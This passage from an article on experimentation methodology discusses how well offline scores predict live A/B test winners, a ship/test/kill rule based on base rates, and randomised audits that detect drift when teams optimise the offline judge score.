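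Over a larger set of 330 tests, κ was 0.141, slightly better than chance. But 44% of the catalogue's winners came from tests without a statistically significant difference. On the significant tests, κ was 0.108 and its interval included zero. The model's predictions matched the unreliable labels better than the reliable ones, perhaps because they reflect the same assumptions the agency makes about what ought to win. Similarly, 15 experienced practitioners agreed with each other fairly well on 50 tests (κ = 0.53) but predicted the real winners no better than chance (κ = −0.03).

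Letting the model abstain when its votes are close may help. When it made predictions only on lopsided votes, it covered 49% of tests and reached a κ of 0.31 on significant results (interval 0.03 to 0.56). Dooskin chose that cut-off from four after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new data.

The ship/test/kill rule accounts for base rates through the average live effect, μ_τ. If most past changes helped, the next one will probably help regardless of its score. A company has to estimate that average from its own changes, because a rule fitted to a catalogue with 76% winners would release far too many changes at a company where most ideas fail.

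### Drift and randomised audits

Once a company starts to use the rule, it stops collecting live results for the changes it releases or rejects on offline scores alone. In the support-agent example, it would run live tests only for offline effects between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large offline gains stopped helping customers, the results of the remaining tests could look the same as before. Schultzberg proves that, without further assumptions, the data are consistent with any share of the untested releases having no benefit.

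This could happen if engineers learned to raise the judge's score without solving customers' problems. In Schultzberg's simulation, 150 candidates arrive in each period. From the seventh period, true offline gains beyond 2 points bring diminishing benefits and eventually harm. The share of releases without benefit rises from about 6% to 31%, or roughly six such releases per period. Monitoring the remaining live tests detects the change in only 1.7% of runs.

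The remedy is to audit a random sample of the planned releases by testing them anyway. Each release can go ahead while a small share of users stays on the old version, so the audit doesn't delay it. The sample should be random because a team that audited only the releases it doubted would learn little about the others. In the example, the audited releases should improve the live outcome by an average of 0.38 points, and a persistent shortfall would be evidence of drift.

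When the simulated team audited a random 40% of releases, it detected the change in 96% of runs, typically after three or four periods, and went back to testing everything. Bad releases after the change fell from 59 to 23 per run. The company could also audit some of the ideas it plans to drop, to find out whether it has begun to discard good ones.

Before the change, the rule lets the team skip live tests for about 29 of every 150 candidates. The other 120 or so need a live test in any case. Auditing 40% of releases adds back about eight small live tests.
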